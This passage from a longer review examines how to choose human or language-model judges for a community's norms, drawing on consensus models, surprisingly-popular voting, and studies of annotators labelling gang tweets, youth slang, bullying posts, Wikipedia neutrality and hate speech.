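A test-maker who compared individual pairs of judges would notice the problem, though, because two judges with a competence of 0.26 should match on only about 53% of yes/no items, and the regulars match on all of them. The three-to-one rule would also have worked if the panel had included one more regular, since the ratio falls to about 2.6 with seven passers-by and three regulars. So the rule misses a second culture when few judges belong to it, which is likely when a test-maker recruits crowdworkers without asking which communities they take part in.

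Other models allow for several answer keys at once. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023), for example, extends consensus theory to find divergent beliefs among subsets of respondents. Such a model might separate the regulars from the passers-by, but the answers alone don't show which group's key is the forum's, so the test-maker still has to find out who takes part in the forum.

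McCoy and Prelec object that consensus models assume the consensus answer is correct. This is a serious weakness in a geography quiz but less serious for norms. A community's norm largely consists of what its members expect of each other, so they can't all be wrong about it in the way they can all be wrong about a geographical fact. But this defence works only if the consensus comes from the community in question.

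### Panels of language models

A panel of LLM judges is likely to violate the independence assumption, since models learn from overlapping text. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) had ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen, answer the World Values Survey as someone from each of ten countries would, then applied consensus theory to the answers. In some subject areas, certain models scored as more "competent" than the average human respondent. They warn that this means only that a model was closer to the majority pattern, not that it knew the culture better.

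They also analysed the models and the people separately. On corruption, the models' consensus answers matched the people's on 80% of questions in ethnically diverse countries and 88% in more homogeneous ones. On science and technology, the matches fell to 36% and 48%, but the main factor still accounted for more of the agreement among the models than among the people. A test-maker who saw only the models' answers would have mistaken that agreement for knowledge. Five of the ten models came from the Qwen family, and each model answered under six prompts, so the 60 sets of answers represented far fewer than 60 independent judges.

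Some of the survey's questions also fit the theory badly. One asks how often the respondent's family has gone without enough food, which has no culturally correct answer. Low agreement on that question is a poor measure of how well a person or model knows the culture.

### Different kinds of error

NLP researchers are more familiar with a method from medicine for judging annotators without an answer key. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) estimates how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes when nobody knows the patient's true condition. Their model gives each judge a separate error rate for every true category, rather than the single competence used in basic consensus theory, so it can distinguish a moderator who removes too much from one who removes too little.

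The procedure starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It uses that guess to estimate each judge's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give an example in which the majority loses. In the forum's terms, suppose that 20% of answers deserve removal and that the procedure has estimated these rates for three judges:

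| Judge | Removes bad answers | Removes good answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 20% |

A and B vote to remove a particular answer and C votes to keep it. Since 20% of answers are bad, the probability that an answer is bad and receives these votes is 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The probability that it is good and receives them is 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability that this answer deserves removal is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three judges voted to remove it. A and B remove so many good answers that their votes are weak evidence.

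Passonneau and Carpenter used the model to label the meanings of 45 English words in context, with up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence. The crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach with trained annotators. The model also assigned confident labels to many sentences containing words on which the trained annotators had shown low agreement. However, anyone who speaks English well is an insider on the meanings of English words, but crowdworkers who share a language may know very little about a particular forum.

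The model has the same weakness as consensus theory. Passonneau and Carpenter note that it cannot separate truth from lies if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers. The eight passers-by are sincere, but they have the same effect. The procedure would start from their majority vote, estimate that they made no errors, and classify the answers the regulars removed as good.

### Asking judges to predict each other

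Asking people one extra question can sometimes reveal the right answer even when only a minority knows it. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people for their own answer and for the percentage of others who would give each answer. Their method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that was more popular than people had predicted.

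Most people who were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania wrongly said yes, and they expected nearly everyone to agree with them. The minority who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also knew that most people would get it wrong. "No" therefore received more votes than the group as a whole had predicted.

The method compares two possible worlds. Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. Most people say yes in both worlds, so a majority for yes doesn't by itself show that yes is correct. People know these two figures but don't know for certain which world they live in, so they predict a yes vote somewhere between 60% and 90%. If the actual vote is 60%, it is below the average prediction, which points to "no".

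Across 490 questions in several subjects, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting, and 48% fewer on questions about state capitals. In another test, art professionals, mostly gallery managers, priced modern artworks. When a work cost $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only about 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, so a majority vote in effect counted the same caution once per person. The surprisingly popular method accepted a high price with only about a quarter of the votes.

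Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that some evidence is widely known and some is concentrated in small groups. He called this a cultural way of thinking about crowds. Knowledge of a forum's norms seems to fit this description, and the method can pick out the two regulars' answer even though they are outvoted. Suppose the ten judges are asked whether the forum's moderators would keep the grandmother story. The eight passers-by say yes and predict that 95% of the panel will agree. The two regulars say no, but they realise that most of the panel don't know the forum, so they predict 85% for "keep". The average prediction for "keep" is 93% but its actual vote is 80%, so "remove" is the surprisingly popular answer.

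But if the regulars assume that the panel is full of people like themselves, they might predict only 10% for "keep". The average prediction then drops to 78%, below the actual 80%, and the wrong answer wins. So the regulars have to know something about the other judges as well as the forum. People tend to overestimate how many others think as they do. McCoy and Prelec cite a study in which students who would wear a sign saying "Repent" around campus predicted that 61% of other students would too, while those who refused predicted 30%.

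Crowdworkers may make poor predictors for a different reason. In the study that used Mechanical Turk, the average predictions were between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. Predictions this close to an even split can rarely overturn a majority, and errors in that study fell by only 14%.

McCoy and Prelec later built these predictions into a model that also estimates each person's expertise. Across seven studies and 220 people, its estimates correlated at 0.79 with people's actual accuracy, compared with 0.74 for a consensus model that used only their answers. The gain is small and requires asking twice as many questions, so the extra questions are mainly worth asking when a test-maker suspects that most of the panel lacks the relevant knowledge.

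### Experience on a real forum

These methods treat competence as fixed, but people who join a forum presumably learn its norms over time. Gürkan and Suchow, in *Learning and enforcing a cultural consensus in online communities* (2022), extended consensus theory to allow for this learning. They studied r/truerateme, a Reddit community whose members rate the attractiveness of faces in photographs from 0 to 10. The community defines the scale itself, and moderators warn people who rate too high or too low. That makes its norm unusually easy to measure.

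The data contained 173,331 ratings by 16,718 users. In the extended model, each user starts with some initial competence, which rises towards a shared maximum as she rates more faces. The model also uses upvotes and moderator comments as evidence. It assumes that a rating gets a smaller share of upvotes the further it is from the consensus, and that moderators sometimes comment on ratings that are far off. Even a large error had at most about a 17% chance of drawing a comment, so a rating without one was not necessarily good.

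Users with more experience gave ratings closer to the consensus, with a correlation of −0.55 between experience and distance from it. Newcomers whose ratings were already close to the consensus also tended to stay longer (a correlation of 0.38). The model assumes that practice improves competence, so its estimates can't prove this. A similar community, r/rateme, provides some independent evidence that enforcement matters. It doesn't impose a scale in the same way, and its members' ratings did not converge as they gained experience.

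Gürkan and Suchow could not tell whether individuals had learned the norm or whether people who rated differently had given up or been driven out. They also assumed that the moderators knew the consensus precisely, and suggested testing this in future work. Long experience is a useful filter under either explanation if a test-maker only wants judges aligned with the norm. The difference matters if she plans to train outsiders, because practice will not help them much if the veterans agreed with the community from the start.

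## What do outsiders miss when they label a community's speech?

Whether training can make an outsider a good judge depends on what she gets wrong. Several research teams have had insiders and outsiders label the same material, and some of the differences between their labels look much easier to fix than others.

### Tweets from Chicago

Researchers at Columbia University wanted software that could pick out tweets likely to lead to gang violence, so that outreach workers could step in early. They started from the account of a 17-year-old self-described gang member who had died in 2014, and followed her contacts to other young people in Chicago who mentioned ties to gangs. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting collection of 1,851 tweets with images, from 173 users. The researchers decided against using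 Mechanical Turk for labeling because the labels required local knowledge and showing the tweets to strangers raised serious privacy problems.

Even the team's own computer scientists had trouble understanding why many photographs showed people holding a handgun by its extended clip. They then learned that an extended clip was a status symbol and that people held the gun that way to show off the clip.

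In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues compared four people who labelled every tweet for aggression, loss (such as grief for a friend) and substance use. Two were "domain experts" whom a local violence-prevention organisation had picked for their knowledge of the area's language and gangs. One was a man in his early twenties from the community, and the other a woman in her late twenties who did outreach work for the organisation. The other two annotators were social work students in their early twenties. They had worked with young people of colour and had about two weeks of training, but lacked experience of life in these neighbourhoods.

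The table shows how often each person used each label.

| Judge | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The students and the experts differed most on aggression. The two students disagreed on only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the two experts, mainly because both students nearly always said a tweet was not aggressive. The figures imply that both students called the same tweet aggressive only about 1% of the time, compared with about 10% for the experts. A test-maker who looked only at raw agreement would have preferred the students, even though the correlation between their labels was 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the experts.

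To find out why the groups differed, a researcher went through 60 of the disputed tweets with the experts. Some differences came from recognising objects, places and people. One expert saw that a handmade card was the kind people make in prison and send home, so she labelled the photograph as loss. Both experts interpreted a house with a queue outside as a place that sold drugs. A drawing of several faces showed well-known local rappers, all of them dead. The experts could also read hand signs. "Throwing up" a gang's sign shows affiliation, while "throwing down" the same sign shows disrespect.

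Experts and students disagreed about aggression in 42% of the 572 tweets with hand signs, compared with 19% of all tweets. The two students did not disagree with each other over hand signs, and a hand sign did not make either of them noticeably more likely to see aggression. Hiring more students would therefore probably not have revealed that the signs mattered.

Outsiders also applied labels where the experts did not. When a picture showed a joint and the two groups disagreed about substance use, the students had applied the label in about 95% of cases. They were not obviously wrong, because Blandfort and colleagues define substance use as discussing or showing any drug except alcohol and cigarettes, which would include a photograph of a joint. The researchers gave the experts no definitions because they wanted to learn from them what the labels should mean. So the students may have been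 applying the written rule while the experts labelled what a local person would find significant.

Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have used the aggression label freely because a missed threat could get someone they knew killed, while the students may have held back to avoid stereotyping young people of colour. If so, part of the gap in the aggression figures reflects caution rather than knowledge. The experts, who typically finished the whole set within 48 hours, also admitted in interviews that they had sometimes picked the wrong label by accident. They disagreed with each other about aggression on 29% of the tweets with hand signs, so knowing what a sign means doesn't settle whether a picture of it is aggressive.

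### How the experts trained the students

*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes the training procedure, which the project had developed with two other experts, young men who had left gangs. The first difficulty was that these men did not think of their knowledge as expertise. They couldn't tell which parts of it were common knowledge, so their explanations left out things the researchers needed. The team dealt with this by having them go through tweets with people who knew nothing about gangs.

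They then wrote out what 185 tweets meant. One tweet in the project's collection seemed to deny a killing, but the experts recognised it as a line from a song by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. In another, the writer said he was smoking "Jay", the name of a rival he had allegedly killed. Naming marijuana after a dead enemy insults the enemy's gang and boasts about the killing. An outsider would probably have overestimated the aggression in the first tweet and underestimated it in the second.

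The students studied these explanations along with gang territories, news articles and videos, and spent time reading 20 of the young people's accounts. They then practised on 100 tweets, following the same steps for each:

1. Write down what the tweet seems to mean, without considering the context.
2. Look up any unfamiliar words, emojis and hashtags.
3. Look into the author, the author's contacts, the replies and any offline events that the tweet refers to.
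4. Compare the new interpretation with the first one, and give evidence for it.

A trainer checked the practice work against the experts' explanations. Each student then labelled 100 tweets a week. Two students labelled each tweet, and an expert or a trainer settled their disagreements.

The experts stayed involved throughout, partly because conflicts between gangs kept changing. They settled the students' disagreements and also labelled a random sample of tweets themselves. This was sensible, because if both students overlook a hand sign, they agree and nobody sends the tweet to an expert.

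Patton and colleagues found another way to catch such cases. After training on only 50 tweets, a simple statistical model could use the images' content to predict where the students and experts would disagree. It scored about 0.55 on F1, compared with a baseline of about 0.25. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of disagreements the model found with the share of its predicted disagreements that were real. A team with little expert time could use such a model to choose which tweets the experts should see.

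The training seems to have taught the students some of the language. One student worked out a tweet that no expert had interpreted, which warned readers against "lacking". The student knew from earlier explanations that "clapped" meant shot and "lacking" meant being caught off guard, in this case without a gun. Frey and colleagues picked this single example to illustrate the method. The 0.84 correlation between the students' combined labels for loss and the experts' is better evidence. But both students had gone through the training, so the comparison doesn't measure how well they would have done without it.

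The experts' explanations also helped the team build a more accurate program for identifying parts of speech. It was 89.8% accurate on these tweets, compared with 81.5% for a standard program for Twitter.

### Slang with a short life

Many parents can't follow their children's language. In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) measured how much parents miss. Generation Alpha (people born from 2010 to 2024) is an age group, not strictly a community, but many of its members pick up the same slang from games and videos. Mehta belongs to Generation Alpha, and her affiliation on the paper is a middle school in California.

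The study collected 100 expressions and tested how well 24 young users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models understood them. The test covered each expression's basic meaning, how that meaning changes with context, and whether the expression could be harmful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and includes only the best and worst of the four models.

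| What the test covered | Young users | Parents | Moderators | Claude | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic meaning | 98.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 68.1 | 58.3 |
| Context | 96.0 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
| Harm | 92.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 42.3 | 32.5 |

Outsiders who know what a community's expressions mean may still miss most of the bullying that uses them. "Let him cook" can be sincere encouragement or mockery, depending on who says it and when. "Is it acoustic" sounds like a question about a guitar, but it is a play on "autistic" and can be an insult. The adults knew the basic meaning of about 70% of the expressions but recognised the potential harm in little more than a third.

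Despite their professional experience with platforms for young people, the moderators did only slightly better than the parents. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Parents did especially badly on expressions less than three months old, understanding 31% of them. A glossary for annotators would quickly go out of date.

The young users' near-perfect scores probably exaggerate the gap between them and the parents. Young users in focus groups had helped establish what the expressions meant, so the scores partly measure agreement among 11- to 14-year-olds. That is a reasonable way to write an answer key for slang, since a word means what its users mean by it, but it makes a score of 98% less surprising. The groups also took different tests. The young users explained expressions in their own words, with screenshots for context, while the parents filled in an online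 questionnaire.

The models had to explain each expression without seeing a conversation, which makes their lead over the adults on context more impressive. All four models are now old, and newer ones have probably learned much of this slang from the web, but young people will have invented more since.

### Posts about bullying and messages between friends

Sometimes only the person involved has the relevant knowledge. *You Don't Know How I Feel*, by Kim, Razi and colleagues, uses "insider" to mean the victim of an incident, which is narrower than a member of a community. The team studied TalkLife, a platform where mostly young people support each other and must choose a category for each post they write. They took 2,000 posts, leaving out any that contained the word "bully" so that the task wouldn't be too easy. Users had filed 1,200 of these posts under bullying and the rest under mental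 health, family, friends or relationships.

Five undergraduates then sorted the posts into the same five categories. All of them had some experience of bullying, either their own or through other people's accounts online. They clearly classed 267 posts as bullying and 1,381 as something else, and were split on the remaining 352. They discussed those in a two-hour workshop and agreed to count a post as bullying only if it was clearly about an experience of bullying.

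The students' Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.47 before the discussion to 0.79 after it, a level of agreement most researchers would be pleased with. But the students labeled only 535 posts as bullying, fewer than half as many as the posts' authors did. The workshop had made the students consistent with each other, but they were applying a rule that none of the posts' authors had helped to write.

The choice of labels affected the classifiers trained on them. One common type of classifier found 72% of the bullying posts in a test when trained on the authors' labels, but only 29% when trained on the students' labels. The version trained on the students' labels raised fewer false alarms, since 80% of the posts it flagged were about bullying, compared with 61% for the other version. However, the test treated the authors' categories as correct, which favoured the version trained on their labels. Both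 versions performed poorly overall, with an accuracy of about 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

The students may also have been right to reject posts such as "Why do people hate me?", which describes no incident. Someone who files a post like that under bullying may know what prompted it, or may just hope sympathetic people will read it there.

Park, Gracie and colleagues (2024), in *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, criticised using these categories as a stand-in for the victim's view, and asked young people directly. A hundred people aged 13 to 21 shared their private Instagram conversations and flagged anything that had made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe. Six undergraduate research assistants, some hardly older than the participants, then read the conversations and applied the same definition.

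The assistants flagged 645 images, videos and other media items, and the young people flagged 41. Only 12 items were on both lists, so the assistants missed 29 of the 41 that had bothered the people involved.

More than half of what the assistants flagged was humorous, often crude memes. Where the sender's relationship to the participant was known, 90% came from friends. The young people flagged only one item from a friend. Most of what they flagged was aimed at them personally and came from acquaintances or strangers. One participant had received 13 selfies from someone who kept asking for ratings of their looks, and the participant had asked the sender to stop. Each photograph was harmless on its own, and the assistants flagged none of them.

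The young people were not reliable judges of everything. They didn't flag their own drinking or drug use, and some didn't flag screenshots they had sent to friends that showed them harassing someone. The definition covered anyone's discomfort, so the person they harassed would presumably have flagged them. Sorting through years of one's own messages is also tedious, which may account for some of the difference in numbers.

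By the insiders' standard, the outsiders on TalkLife flagged too little, while those reading Instagram messages flagged far too much. The most likely explanation is that both groups judged only what they could see, so a sad post looked innocent if it mentioned no bully, and a crude meme looked dangerous. This would also fit the Chicago results, since anyone can spot a joint in a photograph but only some people can recognize an insulting hand sign.

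### Rewriting Wikipedia

Wikipedia's neutrality policy depends much less on context that outsiders can't see. The site publishes the policy with tutorials, examples and answers to common questions, so an outsider can read almost everything an editor is supposed to know. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could apply the policy as editors do, using sentences that editors had flagged as biased, paired with the editors' corrected versions.

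The models first had to label sentences as biased or neutral. Half were biased, so random guessing would score 50%. The best result was 64%, and the average across all models and prompts was 58%. Giving the models the text of the policy or adding ten examples of editors' decisions made no significant difference. ChatGPT 3.5 labeled far too many sentences biased (83% without examples), while Mistral-Medium labeled too many neutral. The models often labeled a sentence biased because of a single strong word. For example, they did this with a sentence that accurately reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, because they attributed the advertisement's opinion to the writer.

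The second task was to correct 200 biased sentences. GPT-4 did this under four sets of instructions, and Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the words it removed with the words the editors had removed, using two measures:

- Recall is the share of the words removed by the editor that the model removed too.
- Precision is the share of the words removed by the model that the editor removed too.

On average, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that editors had removed (its recall), but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had removed (its precision). It also added more words than it removed, whereas the editors mostly deleted. One editor had fixed a sentence by striking out "unfortunately". The model struck it out too, but also made many other changes. Telling the model to change only what was necessary helped somewhat, but even the most restrained version had a precision of only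 47%.

The team then showed 147 American crowdworkers pairs of rewrites, one by an editor and one by GPT-4, without saying which was which. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's version more neutral 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time.

These results show which rewrites lay readers consider more neutral. Ashkinaze and colleagues rightly don't present them as evidence that AI applies Wikipedia's neutrality policy better than Wikipedia's editors do. The crowdworkers were not editors. They had read a short introduction to neutral language and tried three practice questions, of which the typical participant got two right. They gave their own view of which rewrite was more neutral, and nobody asked them which one the editors would accept. The researchers say that a panel of Wikipedia editors would have been ideal but is hard to recruit.

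The crowdworkers may also have been responding partly to something other than neutrality. The model had tidied the grammar and style as well as removing bias, and a smoother sentence may seem more neutral. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people identified the word editors had objected to only 37% of the time. A judge who can't find the biased word has to base her choice on something else. Developers also train models to write text that people in general like, so the crowdworkers' preference for the model's text isn't surprising.

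Comparing the model with the editors also has problems. Each reference label is one editor's correction at one moment, and another editor might have changed more. In some cases the model arguably followed the policy more fully than the editor did. It removed the word "gimmick" from a sentence where an editor had left it in. Where another sentence said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions, the editor wrote "treats", which sounds even more confident, while one of the model's versions had "claims to treat". The precision measure counts some improvements like these as mistakes. But the researchers were the ones who judged them to be improvements, and editors might have had reasons to disagree.

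The models in this study were ChatGPT 3.5, Mistral-Medium and a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. These are several generations old, so the 64% is very weak evidence of what current models can do. The problem with the crowdworkers doesn't depend on the models being weak. If newer models write more smoothly, lay readers may prefer their rewrites by an even larger margin, whether or not editors would accept them.

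### Which mistakes training can cure

The passer-by who wants to keep the grandmother story may not know that the forum has a rule about sources. He may know the rule but think that a grandmother's memories count as a source. He may understand what the regulars mean by a source but think that a story this good deserves an exception. Or he may just have enjoyed the writing. He would label the story "acceptable" in every case, so a test-maker has to ask him why, as the Chicago team did with its experts, before deciding whether to train him.

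Training can give outsiders some of the facts they lack. The Chicago students could learn about the main gangs and their territories, but they could never learn every face and house, and what they learned soon went out of date. Other facts are private, so no course would have told the Instagram assistants whether a message came from a friend or a stranger. A test-maker can sometimes supply such a fact with the item, which takes less effort than training and works better.

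Of the mistakes outsiders make, training helps most with misread language. The student who worked out the tweet about "lacking" had learned the vocabulary well enough to apply it to a new case. But insiders have to keep supplying new words, and the results for three-month-old slang suggest that updating the training once a year would not be enough.

A different standard is harder to correct, because the outsider may already understand the item, and more facts won't help her. Someone from the community has to explain its standard and correct her when she misapplies it. If outsiders have to work out a standard among themselves, they may settle on one of their own, as the students in the bullying study did. Detailed guidelines can make annotators very consistent, as Röttger and colleagues found with hate speech, but this helps only if the guidelines describe the community's standard. Sometimes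 there may be no single standard to teach. One of the Chicago experts labelled 50% more tweets as aggressive than the other did.

Brief training did little to reduce the judges' attraction to good writing. The crowdworkers who got all three practice questions right preferred the model's rewrites about as much as everyone else did. Changing the test would probably work better. Ashkinaze and colleagues had already standardised capitalisation and punctuation spacing before showing anyone the rewrites. A future study could also correct the grammar in both versions, so that the judges have less to go on besides neutrality.

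## Does belonging to a group make someone a judge of its norms?

The Chicago project relied on a local organisation to find people who knew the neighbourhoods. Few test-makers have such help, and many recruit by demographic label instead. They ask for annotators who are, say, Black or over 60, and then treat their answers as the group's.

This practice assumes that groups label things differently on average and that any member can represent the rest. But groups can differ on average even if their members disagree with each other about most items, so evidence that groups differ doesn't show that any one member can represent the group.

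### Small differences between groups

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 American Mechanical Turk workers how offensive they found 15 social media posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearing. The workers also answered questions about their beliefs.

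Black workers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white workers rated them 3.59. These averages were 0.30 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If both groups' ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black worker would find these posts more offensive than a randomly chosen white worker about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

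Workers' beliefs predicted their ratings much better than their race did. Workers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Squaring that correlation, these beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in ratings. The same calculation for race gives about 1%, and would give about 2% if the sample had equal numbers of Black and white workers.

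Black and white workers did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English (d = 0.14), where Black workers might be expected to have the clearest advantage. Five posts are too few to settle whether they do, and race is only a rough guide to who speaks the dialect. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting people who speak African American English, or who understand that its typical words aren't toxic in themselves.

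In a larger experiment, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) looked for differences in how raters judged comments about their own groups. They formed three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of which were chosen because they mentioned one of the two identities.

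Most of the differences were statistically significant but tiny. The odds that a control rater would call a comment toxic were 0.957 times the odds for an LGBTQ rater. So if LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, control raters would call 19.3% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity. The largest gap was on threats, where the odds that a control rater would see a threat were 0.714 times the odds for an African American rater. If African American raters saw threats in 5% of comments, control raters would see them in about 3.6%.

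The pools disagreed more about individual comments than these averages suggest. On about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed. The specialised pools' ratings were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the control pool's, so the differences largely cancelled out. Some of the differences were probably due to chance, since two sets of five similar people would also sometimes differ by a point.

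Recruitment may also have narrowed the gaps. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions about toxicity correctly, and the company that hired them preferred the highest scorers. Although Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of this test, it still favoured people who already shared the researchers' idea of toxicity.

The differences between groups of annotators also depend partly on the instructions they are given. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues had people from four demographic backgrounds annotate arguments in the same documents under four sets of guidelines. The differences between the groups varied widely with the guidelines.

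### Hate against one's own group

In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) used about 136,000 labels from some 8,500 Mechanical Turk workers to test whether people notice hate more readily when it targets their own group. For each group, they compared members' labels on posts targeting that group with other workers' labels on the same posts.

Their measure of bias intensity uses only the cases where the two sides disagree:

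I = (cases where members see more hate − cases where members see less) / all disagreements

Suppose members and non-members disagree in 400 of 1,000 comparisons, and members see more hate in 250 and less in 150. The intensity is then (250 − 150)/400 = 0.25. Most of the values Giorgi and colleagues found were no larger than this. Even at 0.25, members see less hate than non-members in over a third of disagreements.

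Members and non-members differed significantly in how much hate they saw against the group for 16 of the 29 groups tested. Members saw more in ten cases and less in six. The difference was unusually large for some groups, particularly transgender people, older people and Mormons, so a test-maker can't assume that it is always small.

The broader categories also hid opposite tendencies. Across all targets, workers who identified as gay or as transgender women tended to see more hate than other workers, while those who identified as lesbian, as transgender men or as non-binary tended to see less. Goyal and colleagues' LGBTQ pool combined all of these people, which may be one reason its average was so close to the control pool's. Merton's objection to the Insider doctrine applies here because everyone in that pool also belonged to narrower groups, which disagreed with one another.

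Teenagers and young adults generally saw less hate than older workers, possibly because they were more used to the way people talk on social media. If so, the difference comes from experience with the medium, which a test-maker could ask about directly.

### From a group average to one person

Inferring an individual's view from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, but it doesn't follow that a particular white annotator will do so.

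Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much group membership helps predict individual labels. They trained models to predict how each of 5,002 American annotators would label comments for toxicity. The basic model learned from each person's own labels, about 22 on average. A second model had an extra component for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third had the same components, but the researchers shuffled people into the groups at random.

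The real groups were no more useful for prediction than randomly shuffled ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, predictions for women scored 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones. For men, the scores were 67.66 and 67.63. None of the differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation was significant.

This doesn't show that identity is irrelevant. The models already had a sample of each person's labels, and adding the person's gender made no measurable difference. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect group membership to help more with comments about the groups in question, whereas their data covered toxicity in general. But their result suggests an easy alternative to filtering candidates by demographics. A test-maker could have them label a couple of dozen items and see how they judge.

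Gender is an especially doubtful basis for choosing judges. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022) expected men and women to annotate differently, but found no significant differences on the four standard language tasks they examined. But in Sap and colleagues' data, women found the anti-Black posts more offensive than men did (d = 0.32), a gap about as large as the one between Black and white workers.

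The effect of gender probably depends on the task. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) notes as a shortcoming that most studies have looked at only a few identities and a few tasks, such as detecting toxic language. Gender might also matter for judgments unrelated to offence. *MOS-Bias* (2026) cites strong evidence that gender affects how people hear and evaluate sound, and criticises research on speech quality for overlooking it.

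### Agreement inside and outside the group

A test-maker who wants one member to speak for a group needs to know how far its members agree with each other. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, proposed three measures for this:

- In-group cohesion is how much members agree with each other.
- Cross-group cohesion is how much members agree with everyone else.
- The group association index (GAI) is in-group cohesion divided by cross-group cohesion.

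A GAI above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. The researchers mainly measured cohesion with Krippendorff's alpha and a version of it for pairs from different groups. Alpha resembles kappa but works with any number of judges and with missing answers. To check whether a value could be due to chance, they shuffled the annotators' demographic profiles many times and counted how often the random groups produced a value at least as extreme.

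A group can differ from others on average even when its members agree little with each other. In a hypothetical example, members and non-members judge 100 comments, and each person answers independently.

| Comments | Members who say "offensive" | Non-members who say "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 80% | 60% |
| Other 50 | 40% | 20% |

On average, members call 60% of the comments offensive and non-members call 40% offensive. This gap is much larger than any in Goyal and colleagues' data. Two members agree on 68% of the first 50 comments (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 52% of the others, or 60% overall. They would agree on 52% overall by chance, so in-group cohesion is (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.17. A member and a non-member agree on 56% and would agree on 48% by chance, so cross-group cohesion is about 0.15. The GAI is 1.08.

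Now suppose the test-maker picks one member as the judge. Most members think the first 50 comments are offensive and the other 50 are not. The judge will match this majority view on 80% of the first set and 60% of the second, or 70% overall. A randomly chosen non-member will match it on 60% and 80%, which is also 70% overall. Despite the 20-point gap between the groups, one member is no better than one non-member at matching the members' majority view.

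A majority vote of nine members would match the group's majority on about 86% of comments. Nine non-members would do equally well in this example, because the gap between the two groups never moves a comment across the 50% line. But to learn what share of the group finds each comment offensive, the test-maker has to ask members, because even a thousand non-members would give an answer 20 points too low. One member can't supply that share, since she can only say yes or no. With other numbers, a single member would have some advantage over an outsider, but her opinion would still be a poor guide to the group's view whenever the group is split.

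Real groups can be as divided as this one. In one of the datasets that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, 104 Americans judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were safe. The table shows four of the groups.

| Group | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | GAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
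| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Asian women agreed with each other less than they agreed with everyone else, so one Asian woman would have been a poor representative of the others. But there were only nine of them, and the result was no longer significant after a correction for the number of groups tested. White men agreed with each other more than they agreed with everyone else, and that result remained significant after the correction. They tended to call conversations safe, by nearly three to one.

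In the other dataset, about 4,300 people in 21 countries rated offensive posts. Raters from the Indian region agreed with each other barely more than they agreed with the rest of the world (a GAI of 1.04), while the GAI for North Americans was 1.31. Selecting only annotators in India would therefore have done little to produce a shared view of these posts.

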